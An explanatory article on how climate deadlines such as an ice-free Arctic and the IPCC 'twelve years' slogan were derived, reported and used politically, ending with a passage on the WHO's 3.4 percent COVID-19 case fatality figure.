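Current projections put the first ice-free September around the middle of the century or earlier. The IPCC concluded in 2021 that it would probably come before 2050 under every emissions scenario it considered. Alexandra Jahn and colleagues agreed in a 2024 review, and did not rule out the 2020s or 2030s.

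The first ice-free day could come sooner. In 2024, Céline Heuzé and Jahn examined simulations from several climate models and found that the day could come as early as three years after conditions like those of 2023, or not before 2100. They studied the nine runs in which it came within three to six years and called such an outcome unlikely. Some news reports announced that the Arctic could be ice-free by 2027, giving the earliest date in the range without saying how probable it was.

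### How climate sceptics use the missed dates

Critics mocked the forecasts as soon as the dates passed. In September 2013 the *Mail on Sunday* reported that the ice had grown by 60 percent in a year and reminded readers that the BBC had reported a forecast of ice-free summers by 2013. The increase was measured from 2012, the lowest year on record. A year later the news site CNSNews published an article on Gore's missed date, which a blog copied under the title *No global warming more arctic ice* (2014).

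Opponents also used the dates against later climate campaigns. In September 2019 the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, released a list of failed environmental predictions that included Gore's. News outlets covered the list on the eve of a worldwide climate strike, and the Washington Free Beacon's *Decades of Failed Eco-Pocalypse Predictions* covered it alongside Greta Thunberg's testimony to Congress. Critics similarly call RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, a failed prediction.

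Sceptics have dropped qualifiers too. A Facebook post claimed Gore had said flatly that the North Pole "will be ice-free in the summer by 2013". Putterman (2021) rated it "Mostly True" in *Fact-checking claims that Al Gore said all Arctic ice will be gone*, because Gore had said something similar. Full Fact's *There wasn’t more polar ice “than ever” in 2015* describes another post, which attributed to him the invented words "I predict the ice caps will melt by 2014". That quote omits the summer, the probability and the scientist Gore was citing, and "ice caps" also takes in the Antarctic.

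Some sceptics use the missed date as evidence that the ice is not shrinking. A newsletter by jjmilt, *Remembering Al Gore's 2009 Warning of 'Ice Free' North Polar Ice Caps*, compares 4.72 million square kilometres of ice in 2021 with 4.16 million in 2007. But 2007 was an exceptionally low year, and measuring growth from it is much the same mistake as forecasting by extending a line down to it. In 2023 a Facebook user set Gore's words against a chart of the ice growing in winter and shrinking in summer. Nguyen (2023) explained in *Chart on Arctic sea ice extent has no bearing on Al Gore* that this seasonal cycle has nothing to do with the long-term trend.

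### Rode and Fischbeck's list of failed predictions

For *Apocalypse now?* (2021), David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe, the oldest from 1970. By the end of 2020 the dates of 48 had passed, and all 48 predictions were wrong. About 43 percent of the 79 contained no mention of uncertainty about the date. The catastrophe was an average of 22 years away in predictions made before 2000 and 21 years away in later ones, though only 11 were made before 2000.

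Rode argues that truly apocalyptic forecasts "can only ever be observed in their failure". This is true of the literal end of the world, which would leave nobody to record it, but people could observe most climate disasters. Satellites would detect an ice-free September, and people would notice a collapse of harvests. Still, until a given catastrophe happens, every dated prediction of it has either failed or not yet come due.

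A run of failed predictions is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, at least against forecasters who gave probabilities. If a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening in each decade, the chance that five decades pass without it is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent. Failed predictions count much more heavily against forecasters such as the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who described his predictions of environmental collapse as near certain.

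Some of the predictions also had conditions. Carnegie Mellon's press release *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021) lists among the failures Prince Charles's warnings of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if the world did not act. Such a warning isn't necessarily wrong if its date passes without a visible collapse, because a collapse could become unavoidable years before anyone sees it. But he repeated the warning with a new date after the old one had passed, which does count against him.

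The sample is also unsuitable for estimating how often climate forecasts fail. In *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* (2019), Rode and Fischbeck say they took predictions by "various public figures" from online sources and internet searches. Such searches favour famous statements, and opponents help to make failed predictions famous. A list of apocalyptic predictions also leaves out forecasts that underestimated the change, such as the IPCC's end-of-century date for an ice-free Arctic summer. Hausfather and colleagues tested published temperature projections whether or not they were alarming, and found most of them consistent with observations.

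Rode and Fischbeck's comparison of speakers is more informative. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81 percent of their forecasts, while other people did so in less than half of theirs. Forecasts that didn't mention uncertainty produced more search results. The researchers suspect that the media are biased against uncertainty more than against science. But famous people get more attention whatever they say, so fame may explain part of the difference. The list also doesn't show whether failed forecasts reduce trust, which other researchers have studied with experiments.

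Scientists have been advised to make smaller, more frequent forecasts, with stated uncertainties, so that the public can learn how reliable the forecasters are. Arctic researchers have collected forecasts of September ice extent every summer since 2008. In 2014, Julienne Stroeve and colleagues reviewed the first six years of these forecasts and found that they did well when the ice stayed near its long-term trend and badly when it didn't, as in 2012 and 2013.

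## Where the "twelve years" in the 2018 climate report came from

On 8 October 2018 the IPCC published a special report on global warming of 1.5°C. The same day, newspapers said the world had twelve years left, and the number soon became a slogan for school strikers, protest groups and politicians. The number doesn't appear in the IPCC's summary for policymakers. People have derived it from three different results: the trend in warming, the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit, and the emission cuts that modellers calculated for 2030. All three give a date around 2030, but the date means something different in each.

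### What governments asked for and what the IPCC concluded

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to hold warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and try to limit it to 1.5°C. Small island states had pressed for the lower limit, and its inclusion surprised most climate researchers. The Oxford physicist Myles Allen, who helped lead the 2018 report's opening chapter, recalled in *Why 1.5° C Matters* (2023) that some sceptical governments accepted the limit only if the IPCC would study it. The Paris conference therefore invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and the emissions compatible with it. The scientists had little more than two years, compared with six or seven for a normal IPCC cycle, and much of the research they needed did not yet exist.

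Allen, Babiker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC*, estimated that human activity had already warmed the world by about 1.0°C, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.2°C. They projected that coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90 percent at 1.5°C and by more than 99 percent at 2°C. An ice-free Arctic summer would occur about once a century at 1.5°C and at least once a decade at 2°C. They also judged that past emissions alone were unlikely to take warming to 1.5°C, so the outcome still depended on future emissions.

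### The warming trend

The IPCC wrote that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current pace. That is 12 to 34 years from 2018. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the "twelve years" slogan to the early end of this range.

Allen went through the arithmetic in *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (2019), an article addressed to young climate activists. His best estimate was that warming had just passed 1.0°C and was rising by a little more than 0.2°C per decade. At exactly 0.2°C,

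(1.5 − 1.0) / 0.2 = 2.5 decades,

which gives 2043. The slightly faster real rate brings the date to about 2040. But the world might already have warmed by 1.2°C and be warming by 0.25°C per decade, since both figures were well within the uncertainty. In that case

(1.5 − 1.2) / 0.25 = 1.2 decades,

which is twelve years and gives 2030. The inputs could also be wrong in the other direction. From 0.8°C, at 0.2°C per decade, the world would take 35 years to reach 1.5°C.

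On this reading, "twelve years" keeps one end of a range and omits the other end and the assumption that warming continues at its current rate. The date also refers to long-term, human-caused warming. Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* explained that natural variations can push a single year past 1.5°C earlier.

Later research moved the best estimate towards the early end of the range. Hausfather (2021), in *What the new IPCC report says about when world may pass 1.5C*, pointed out that the 2018 report's supplementary tables already contained a second estimate of about 2033 to 2035 for scenarios with strong emission cuts. The IPCC's next major assessment, in 2021, put the date between 2030 and 2035, depending on emissions. One reason was that researchers had revised the temperature records and found the late nineteenth century about 0.1°C cooler than they had thought, which brings the date forward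 by five years at 0.2°C of warming per decade. Another was that warming was faster than 0.2°C per decade.

People who said 2030 were therefore closer to the current estimate than people who said 2040. But 2030 is only the year in which warming might reach 1.5°C, and the calculation doesn't predict a catastrophe that year. Nor does it mean the world could wait twelve years to cut emissions. Carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet until net emissions reach zero, so if warming were on course to reach 1.5°C in 2030, stopping it there would require almost eliminating emissions by then.

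### The carbon budget

A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit and have a given chance of staying below a given level of warming. It can be calculated because the warming from carbon dioxide is nearly proportional to the total people have ever emitted, at roughly 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. A tonne emitted this year uses up as much of the budget as a tonne emitted in ten years' time.

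By the end of 2017 people had used up about 2,200 billion tonnes of the budget for 1.5°C, and they were emitting about 42 billion more each year. Allen and colleagues estimated that 580 billion tonnes remained for a 50 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C, and 420 billion for a 66 percent chance. At constant emissions,

580 / 42 = 13.8 years and 420 / 42 = 10 years.

The two answers come from the same climate science and differ only in how much risk the user accepts. Even the smaller budget leaves a one in three chance of passing 1.5°C.

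The way of measuring temperature matters as well. Climate modellers generally use the temperature of the air everywhere, while historical records combine air temperatures over land with water temperatures at sea. The second measure shows less warming so far, which leaves a larger budget:

| Temperature measure | Chance of staying below 1.5°C | Remaining budget (billion tonnes) | Years at 42 billion tonnes a year |
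|---|---|---|---|
| Air everywhere | 50% | 580 | 14 |
| Air everywhere | 66% | 420 | 10 |
| Air over land, water at sea | 50% | 770 | 18 |
| Air over land, water at sea | 66% | 570 | 14 |

None of these is twelve, although twelve is halfway between 10 and 14. In *World Is on Track to Exceed its "Carbon Budget" in 12 Years*, the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, calculated that constant emissions would exhaust the budget of 570 billion tonnes in 2030. At 42 billion tonnes a year, the budget would last until the middle of 2031, so the institute presumably assumed slightly higher emissions.

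A difference of a year or two is small beside the uncertainty in the budget. The IPCC put the uncertainty in the climate's response at 400 billion tonnes in either direction, which is almost ten years of emissions. Success or failure in cutting methane and other pollutants could change the budget by another 250 billion tonnes either way, and emissions from wetlands and thawing permafrost could reduce it by up to 100 billion this century.

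The budget also shows why nobody could safely wait twelve years. Twelve years at 42 billion tonnes comes to 504 billion, more than the whole budget for a 66 percent chance. It would leave 76 billion of the budget for a 50 percent chance, less than two years' worth. If emissions instead began to fall immediately and in a straight line, the 420 billion tonnes would last 20 years, because average emissions over the period would be only half as high:

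½ × 42 × 20 = 420.

Asayama and colleagues describe how researchers turned a temperature limit into a carbon budget, and the budget into an amount of time left, which two institutes displayed on their websites as a countdown clock. The clock slows down when emissions fall, stops when they reach net zero and runs backwards if people remove carbon dioxide from the air. When the clock reaches zero, it means only that the world has emitted enough for a one in three or a one in two chance of passing 1.5°C, depending on the budget.

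### The emission pathways

Modellers also worked out how emissions could fall over the century without taking warming far above 1.5°C. Some of these pathways involve overshoot, meaning that warming passes a limit for a time and later returns below it. In pathways with no overshoot, or less than 0.1°C, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. The middle half of these pathways had cuts of 40 to 60 percent by 2030. Most pathways that stayed below 2°C cut emissions by about 25 percent by 2030 and reached net zero around 2070.

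In this version, the twelve years run from 2018 to the 2030 milestone. It assumes that the world is aiming for 1.5°C and accepts a chance of between one in two and two in three of achieving it. It also depends on removing carbon dioxide from the air later. All the pathways with little or no overshoot included removing a total of between about 100 and 1,000 billion tonnes over the century.

In Inside Climate News' *What Does '12 Years to Act on Climate Change' Really Mean?*, Scott Denning, an atmospheric scientist at Colorado State University, said scientists had calculated a realistic "glide path" to a carbon-free economy. People summarised this as halving emissions in a decade, he said, and then oversimplified it to "12 years left". Drew Shindell, a lead author of the IPCC's chapter on emission cuts, told the same reporter that a good start in the 2020s was essential to reaching net zero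 by mid-century at a reasonable cost.

The 2030 milestone makes sense only if cuts begin at once. Halving emissions between 2018 and 2030 would have required cuts of about 5.6 percent a year. Waiting until 2024 to start would have raised that to about 11 percent a year, and total emissions would still have been higher. The IPCC therefore concluded that the world could avoid overshoot and reliance on large-scale carbon removal only if emissions began to fall "well before 2030". Missing the milestone would mean a higher peak temperature and more carbon dioxide to remove, but further cuts would still reduce the damage.

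### From the report to the headline

The best-known version of the number comes from a Guardian article, *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN* (Watts, 2018). Watts began by saying that scientists had warned there was "only a dozen years" to keep warming to 1.5°C, beyond which even half a degree would significantly worsen the risks of drought, floods and extreme heat. He did not explain how he arrived at the number, but the only date in his article that was twelve years away is 2030, the deadline for the 45 percent cut, so he probably took it from the pathways. He didn't mention the range of 2030 to 2052 from which Asayama and colleagues derive the slogan.

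The Guardian also published the story as *Global warming must not exceed 1.5C, warns landmark UN report* (2018), with an opening sentence that gave no number of years. The web address of the "12 years" version still contains this other headline, which suggests that the editors added the twelve years later.

The opening sentence of the "12 years" version made clear that the number referred to 1.5°C and that the risks would increase with further warming, but The Guardian's headline replaced 1.5°C with "catastrophe". The summary of the newspaper's live coverage, *IPCC climate change report calls for urgent action* (2018), went further and gave the world 12 years to "avoid catastrophic environmental breakdown". The IPCC had described risks that were higher at 1.5°C than at present and higher still at 2°C, but it had not named a year when they would become catastrophic.

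Piers Forster, one of the report's authors, kept more of the original meaning when he told the University of Leeds that to prevent warming of more than 1.5°C, "we must halve our emissions in 10 years". He rounded the number but kept the goal and the size of the cut. In August 2019 the US senator Bernie Sanders turned the milestone for 1.5°C into a condition for a habitable planet, saying there were "less than 11 years left to transform our energy system" if the planet was to remain "healthy and habitable".

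Scientists bear some responsibility for the deadline. Debra Roberts, who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on climate impacts, told Watts that the report was "a line in the sand". But Allen rejected the slogan in his 2019 article. He wrote that it was misleading if it meant that climate chaos would begin in twelve years, because the IPCC had drawn no such boundary at 1.5°C. He argued that another quarter of a degree by 2030 would not feel like Armageddon to most of the teenagers then on strike, and asked what they would think when it didn't. He also found the slogan misleading if it meant that the world had twelve years to act, because the world had to act immediately and might still fail. Each year without cuts added another 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that somebody might later have to remove, which would cost £8 trillion at £200 a tonne.

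Tipping points complicate this argument. The IPCC wrote that warming of around 1.5 to 2°C could trigger instability in the Antarctic ice sheet or irreversible loss of the Greenland ice sheet, and raise sea levels by several metres over hundreds to thousands of years. Climate scientist Daniel Swain told Inside Climate News that no single threshold decides whether the climate is habitable, but that twelve years could be too late for some of the ice sheets. If Swain is right, the slogan could be too lenient as well as too alarming, because a slow disaster could become unavoidable before 2030 without a visible catastrophe that year.

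### The 1.5°C budget in 2026

A group of climate scientists updates the IPCC's main figures every year. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, estimated that human-caused warming had reached 1.37°C in 2025 and was increasing by 0.27°C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4°C. Allen's calculation then gives

(1.5 − 1.37) / 0.27 = 0.48 decades,

or about five years. The best estimate is now around 2030, the year that was at the early end of the IPCC's range in 2018.

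To calculate the remaining budget, Forster and colleagues started from average human-caused warming of 1.24°C over 2016 to 2025, which left 0.26°C. They expected other pollutants to account for 0.10°C of that, leaving 0.16°C for carbon dioxide. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, this allows about 356 billion tonnes from the middle of the decade. They subtracted 213 billion that people had emitted by the end of 2025 and 7 billion for effects such as thawing permafrost:

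356 − 213 − 7 = 136.

Forster and colleagues published a figure of 130 billion tonnes for a 50 percent chance, and the small difference is probably due to rounding. At 42 billion tonnes a year, that budget would last a little over three years from the start of 2026. For a 67 percent chance, they gave 80 billion tonnes, or just under two years. The budget for an 83 percent chance was 30 billion tonnes, which the world has already used up.

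Emissions explain most of the fall in the budget since 2018. Subtracting eight years of emissions from the original 580 billion tonnes would leave about 245 billion. Most of the remaining difference comes from a better understanding of aerosols, tiny polluting particles that cool the planet. As countries burn less fossil fuel, this cooling will fade and expose more of the warming from greenhouse gases. Allowing for this loss of cooling took about 100 billion tonnes off the budget.

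In November, a different team's paper, Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), gave a larger figure of 150 billion tonnes for the remaining budget, or less than four years of current emissions. The team's previous estimate, in Future Earth's *Global Carbon Budget* (2025), was 170 billion. The budget had shrunk by only 20 billion tonnes in a year when the world was on course to emit 43.3 billion. Estimates that can shift by half a year's emissions between editions are too imprecise to support a clock that counts down in seconds.

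The world has not followed the pathways behind the 45 percent figure. Carbon dioxide emissions are slightly higher than the 42 billion tonnes a year that the IPCC reported in 2018. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme concluded that overshoot of 1.5°C was "imminent and unavoidable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). In the programme's lowest scenario, warming peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. That scenario requires cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 18 percent by 2030 and 45 percent by 2035. Governments' current pledges would cut them by only 5 to 8 percent by 2030 and 11 to 15 percent by 2035.

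Forster and colleagues also calculated budgets for higher limits. For a 50 percent chance of staying below 1.7°C, the world could emit another 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, which would take about twelve years at the present rate.

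## How the twelve-year deadline was used in politics

Within months of the IPCC's October 2018 report, school strikers, Extinction Rebellion and several candidates for the US presidency were telling audiences that the world had twelve years left. This is deadline framing, which presents a problem as having a fixed time to act before it is too late. Asayama and colleagues wrote in 2019 that headlines about the deadline had "sparked" calls for radical action, citing the school strikes, Extinction Rebellion, the Green New Deal and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. They did not test this claim, and the first three had begun before the headlines appeared.

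### Newspaper coverage

*Now or Never* (Boykoff and Pearman, 2019) examines how journalists turned the 2030 milestone in the IPCC's report into a deadline. *Communicating climate futures* (Painter, Marshall and Leitzell, 2024) cites their findings that climate coverage worldwide rose 43 percent from September to October 2018 and that many articles gave 2030 as a deadline for action.

Boykoff's research group, the Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO), was tracking 62 newspapers at the time. MeCCO's *2018 Year End Retrospective* shows that coverage peaked in October and attributes this mainly to the IPCC report. The 43 percent rise covers climate stories of all kinds, so it indicates how much attention the report attracted but doesn't measure how many readers saw the deadline.

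The attention didn't last. Columbia Journalism Review found that hard news coverage fell by 60 percent the day after publication, and the watchdog group Media Matters found that most leading American newspapers did not mention the report on their homepages. Five major US newspapers published a monthly record of 797 climate stories in September 2019, according to Common Dreams (2020). That was eleven months after the report, when the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg was visiting the United States. By then protesters were probably doing more than the report to keep climate change in the news.

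Some journalists immediately objected to the tone of the coverage. Axios' *How the climate debate changed this week* (2018) warned that some stories inaccurately implied "act now or we all die". A writer in The Nation complained that the coverage left out the condition: "We're only doomed if we change nothing."

### School strikes and Extinction Rebellion

Thunberg began her strike outside the Swedish parliament on 20 August 2018, seven weeks before the IPCC report, so the twelve-year figure cannot have caused it. She later used it at Davos in January 2019, saying that the world was less than twelve years from being unable to undo its mistakes. In April she told British MPs that around 2030 the world would set off an irreversible chain reaction that would probably end civilisation, unless it had at least halved its emissions by then.

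She was more exact at the United Nations that September, where she said that halving emissions in ten years gave only a 50 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C, and that at current emissions the carbon budget for a 67 percent chance would run out in less than eight and a half years. Including the probability made her warning more alarming, because the popular deadline was quoted without its one in two risk of failure.

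More than a million people joined the worldwide strike of 15 March 2019. The strikes grew as the slogan spread, but Thunberg was also becoming famous, so the timing alone can't show which mattered more.

The founders of Extinction Rebellion, a British protest group that uses civil disobedience, had been planning it since the spring of 2018 and launched it publicly on 31 October, three weeks after the report. The report may have helped them recruit, and the group's members used the twelve-year figure, but they demanded that Britain reach net-zero emissions by 2025, a date that didn't come from the IPCC.

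### Ocasio-Cortez and the Green New Deal

On 21 January 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a newly elected Democratic member of Congress, spoke at an event in New York. Sloat reported in *AOC's "12 Years" Comment Is From This UN Report From October 2018* that she described young people as thinking, "The world is gonna end in 12 years if we don't address climate change." Unlike many headlines, her sentence kept an "if", but it replaced the consequence, a higher chance of passing 1.5°C, with the end of the world.

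Other Democrats repeated the number, including at least five presidential candidates, according to a count by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. In March, the Associated Press found "no scientific consensus" for the claim, according to The Washington Times (2019). On 12 May, Ocasio-Cortez wrote on Twitter that Republicans were taking "dry humor + sarcasm" literally, and that doing so would take "the social intelligence of a sea sponge", The Daily Dot reported.

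Her explanation is plausible for the claim that the world would end, but not for the twelve-year deadline. In April she had repeated that only twelve years remained, and told people who wanted to joke about it that their grandchildren would not laugh.

The Green New Deal, a plan to cut emissions through public investment and guaranteed jobs, was already part of her election campaign in June 2018. The resolution that she and Senator Ed Markey introduced in February 2019 draws on the IPCC report but doesn't include the twelve-year slogan. It calls for a ten-year national mobilisation and repeats the range of cuts for 2030 from the IPCC's pathways, along with the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. However, it applies the range to all greenhouse gases, while the IPCC had calculated it for carbon dioxide. The Senate blocked a version of the resolution in March, when most Democrats voted "present"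 to protest the Republicans' decision to force an early vote.

### Emergency declarations and Britain's net-zero law

Darebin, a council in Melbourne, declared a climate emergency in 2016, two years before the IPCC report. The idea spread much faster after the report. Bristol's council declared an emergency in November 2018 and set a goal of carbon neutrality by 2030.

On 1 May 2019, the House of Commons approved a motion to declare a climate emergency without a vote. The motion cited the IPCC's 2030 milestone with its condition, as a requirement for limiting warming to 1.5°C. This is direct evidence that the milestone behind the slogan mattered. But Extinction Rebellion, whose demands included declaring an emergency, had also just spent more than a week blocking roads in London, where police made over 1,000 arrests.

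The link between the slogan and Britain's net-zero law is weaker. In April 2018, six months before the headlines, the energy minister Claire Perry announced that the government would ask its climate advisers to review the country's long-term target once the IPCC had reported. The advisers recommended net zero by 2050, and in June 2019 this replaced the legal target of an 80 percent cut from 1990 levels. The 2050 date matched the year in which the IPCC's 1.5°C pathways reached net zero, not the 2030 milestone. The protests may still have made it easier for ministers to accept the advice.

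### The case against a deadline

Asayama and colleagues argue that the deadline was the last of several attempts to quantify dangerous climate change. In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without defining the word. Researchers and officials considered measuring danger by greenhouse gas concentrations, ocean heat or sea level, but settled on temperature, and from the mid-1990s increasingly used a limit of 2°C. The Paris Agreement added 1.5°C, which campaigners began to treat as the safe limit after the 2018 report. Researchers converted the limit into a carbon budget and the budget into a date. The date still depended on a judgement about how much harm was acceptable, but the public could easily take it for a fact of nature.

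Asayama and colleagues warn that policymakers under pressure to meet a deadline may look for ways to extend it. They could let temperatures exceed the limit and count success from the year when temperatures fall back to it. They could also reflect sunlight away from the Earth, which would hold temperatures down without reducing carbon dioxide. Asayama and colleagues compare this to borrowing time, because the world would still have to remove the carbon dioxide later.

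They also fear that politicians could use a declared emergency to justify such technology, or more authoritarian government. In *What do we mean when we say climate change is urgent?*, Wilson and Orlove (2019) discuss a related danger, that people who believe there is no time to wait may treat deliberation and dissent as delays. The third trouble is that people may stop believing climate scientists if the date passes without a visible disaster.

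So far there is little sign of the second danger. The British motion was not binding and gave ministers no new powers. It is harder to judge whether the slogan led to extension. Governments and scientists now talk openly of overshoot, as Asayama and colleagues expected, but the IPCC's 2018 pathways already included it. The world is passing 1.5°C because emissions stayed high, so officials would have had to revise their plans even if nobody had used the slogan.

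Asayama and colleagues wanted the IPCC to challenge the deadline publicly. According to Pearce and Lindemer in *Communications*, the IPCC never issued an official clarification, although the number had spread beyond activists to the World Economic Forum and the UN Environment Programme. The IPCC tells its spokespeople to avoid anything that could look like advocacy. It had spent years building its authority against sceptics, but the people now accused of misreading it wanted faster action. Individual scientists such as Myles Allen objected, but they couldn't speak for the IPCC.

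### The case for a date

Asayama and colleagues accept that degrees and tonnes convey little urgency to most people and that time is easier to grasp. The climate blog HotWhopper (2019) called their article "very silly" because its objections would apply to any deadline. Deadlines for submitting a thesis or repaying a mortgage, for example, are useful even though somebody might cheat to meet them.

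The comparison with a mortgage leaves out enforcement. A bank can repossess a house, but no one has similar power over the world's governments if they miss the 2030 deadline. A deadline is more like a mortgage when it binds a particular government to a particular cut. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order, won by the environmental group Urgenda, that the state cut emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The figure came from an IPCC range for rich countries, and the Netherlands narrowly met it, with help from the pandemic. In Britain, the High Court ruled in 2022 that the government's net-zero strategy was unlawful because ministers had not adequately shown how it would meet the legal limits on emissions. A court could not enforce "Twelve years to save the planet" in this way, because the slogan doesn't specify who must do what.

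UCF, the University of Central Florida, also reported an experiment in which an article with a deadline did not make readers disengage.

### Three years, twelve years, three years

The 2018 deadline was not the first. In June 2017 Christiana Figueres, who had led the UN's climate secretariat during the Paris negotiations, and several co-authors published "Three years to safeguard our climate" in *Nature*. They wrote that if emissions kept rising or stayed level beyond 2020, the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable", and set out what the world should achieve by 2020. In June 2020 the environmental law scholar Jesse Reynolds checked their targets in Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020):

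| Target for 2020 | Latest figure Reynolds found |
|---|---|
| At least 30% of electricity from renewables | 26.4% in 2019 |
| Electric vehicles at least 15% of new car sales | 2.6% in 2019 |
| Cities upgrade at least 3% of buildings a year to zero or near-zero emissions | All renovations, of any standard, under 1.5% in 2019 |
| At least $1 trillion a year for climate action | $546 billion in 2018 |
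| More than $810 billion a year in green bonds | Perhaps $255 billion in 2019 |

Reynolds found that the world had met none of the specific targets and was not on track to meet any. Emissions fell in 2020, but only because of the pandemic, and they were already rebounding. He expected advocates to set a new deadline, which he thought would discourage supporters and give opponents an argument to use against them.

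The 2017 warning in *Nature* was still partly right. JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026) confirms that limiting warming to 1.5°C without overshoot became unattainable after emissions failed to fall. But the warning gave a single date for both Paris limits, and the lowest projected peak, about 1.7°C, would still be below the higher limit of 2°C.

Another three-year deadline followed in April 2022. The IPCC had found that emissions peaked "between 2020 and at the latest before 2025" in the pathways it examined that limited warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. Journalists widely reported that emissions must peak by 2025. Inside Climate News' *One Last Climate Warning in New IPCC Report*, for example, said that emissions needed to peak "in the next three years". This wording sounded as if emissions could safely rise until then.

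The misunderstanding arose partly because many of the models calculate emissions only every five years. Suppose a model gives 59 billion tonnes for 2020, 50 billion for 2025 and 34 billion for 2030. Emissions are already well down by 2025, so they must have peaked earlier, but the model has no results for 2021 to 2024. The researchers can report only that the peak came between 2020 and 2025. The year 2025 then became a deadline, although the pathways assumed that cuts had begun soon after 2020. According to Painter and colleagues, the BBC later clarified that emissions needed to start falling immediately.

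A peak in emissions before 2025 would not by itself have been enough to limit warming to 1.5°C. The summary table in *What the new IPCC report says about how to limit warming* (Hausfather, 2022) gives the same typical peak period, 2020 to 2025, for pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C, 2°C and even 2.5°C. The pathways differ in how fast emissions fall afterwards. In the 1.5°C pathways with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fall 48 percent by 2030. The World Resources Institute kept the condition in its summary, writing that emissions peak before 2025 "in pathways that limit warming to 1.5 degrees C".

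By this time journalists were using explicit doomsday deadlines less often. Painter and colleagues examined 252 online articles about the IPCC's 2021 and 2022 reports from Britain, the United States, India, Africa and the Reuters news agency. Only 15, or 6 percent, combined a date or number of years with language such as "catastrophe" without rejecting the idea. Another 70 used softer last-chance language such as "now or never", a category that included the 2025 peak.

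### The 2030 date in 2025 and 2026

As 2030 approaches, officials speak less about avoiding 1.5°C and more about limiting overshoot. In its 2025 report, the UN Environment Programme found that the world was "very likely" to pass 1.5°C within the decade and urged governments to keep any overshoot "temporary and minimal", according to Carbon Brief. In October 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said the world had failed to avoid overshooting 1.5°C in the next few years, but he still called for bringing warming back below 1.5°C by the end of the century.

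In a statement for the UN climate conference in November 2025, climate modellers said much the same and offered benchmarks for 2035, according to the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft. They also estimated that every five years of delay adds about 0.1°C of warming and requires removing another 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide later, nearly as much as the world emits in five years.

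The peak in emissions has also moved. Fossil emissions were on course to rise by 1.1 percent in 2025, according to Drilled, a climate news site. IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, reported that year that global emissions could peak before 2030.

Governments still use 2030 for narrower goals. At the 2023 climate conference they agreed to work towards tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by then, and Britain's Labour government has promised a largely carbon-free electricity supply by the same year. Some campaigners still count down to a deadline. The Climate Clock in New York's Union Square, started in 2020, fell below four years in July 2025.

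Opponents of climate policy also still cite old warnings. Media Matters' *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision* quotes the Fox News host Greg Gutfeld as saying in May 2026 that the United Nations had "rescinded all dire predictions". He was talking about the retirement of a high-emissions scenario, not the 2030 date, which had not yet passed.

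## The WHO's 3.4 percent death rate, March 2020

On 3 March 2020 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general, told reporters that "about 3.4% of reported COVID-19 cases have died" worldwide, whereas seasonal flu "generally kills far fewer than 1% of those infected" (Healthcare Purchasing News, *WHO Director reports that globally, about 3.4% of reported COVID-19 cases*, 2020). The 3.4 percent was correct for the cases that countries had reported by then. But many people took it for the chance that someone who caught the virus would die, which was probably several times lower. The figure involved no assumption about the future, and the condition they missed was that its denominator included only reported cases.

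### Cases and infections

By that day countries had reported 90,893 cases and 3,110 deaths:

3,110 / 90,893 = 0.034, or 3.4 percent.

The 3.4 percent figure is a case fatality rate, which divides deaths by diagnosed or reported cases. An infection fatality rate divides deaths by all infections, including undiagnosed ones. A planner needs the infection fatality rate to estimate how many people would die if half a country caught the virus. Rudan (2020), in *Answering the initial 20 questions on COVID-19 (January-February 2020)*, described how a reader who applied the early case fatality rate of about 2 percent to the world's 7.5 billion people would wrongly expect 150 million deaths.

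During an epidemic, dividing reported deaths by reported cases introduces two opposing errors. Many mild infections go uncounted, as with swine flu, which makes the ratio overstate the danger to an infected person. But some patients already counted as cases will die later, which makes it understate the danger. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to WHO Director-General's comments*, the London epidemiologist John Edmunds said this simple division would almost certainly give the wrong answer unless the two errors happened to cancel.

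To see the effect of missing infections, suppose that 1 percent of infected people die. Then 3,110 deaths imply

3,110 / 0.01 = 311,000 infections,

or 3.4 for every reported case. The real total on 3 March would have been higher still, because the people who had died caught the virus weeks earlier and it had kept spreading since.

The delay can matter just as much. Verity, Okell and colleagues (2020), in *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019*, found that patients who died did so 17.8 days after their first symptoms, on average. Early in China's epidemic, cases were growing at a rate of 0.14 a day, which multiplies them about twelvefold in that time:

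e^(0.14 × 17.8) ≈ 12.

By March this error had shrunk in China, where the epidemic had slowed, but it was large in countries where the virus had just begun to spread. The worldwide ratio rose to 4.5 percent by 25 March and about 7 percent in late April, then fell to about 2 percent by the end of the year as countries tested more people.

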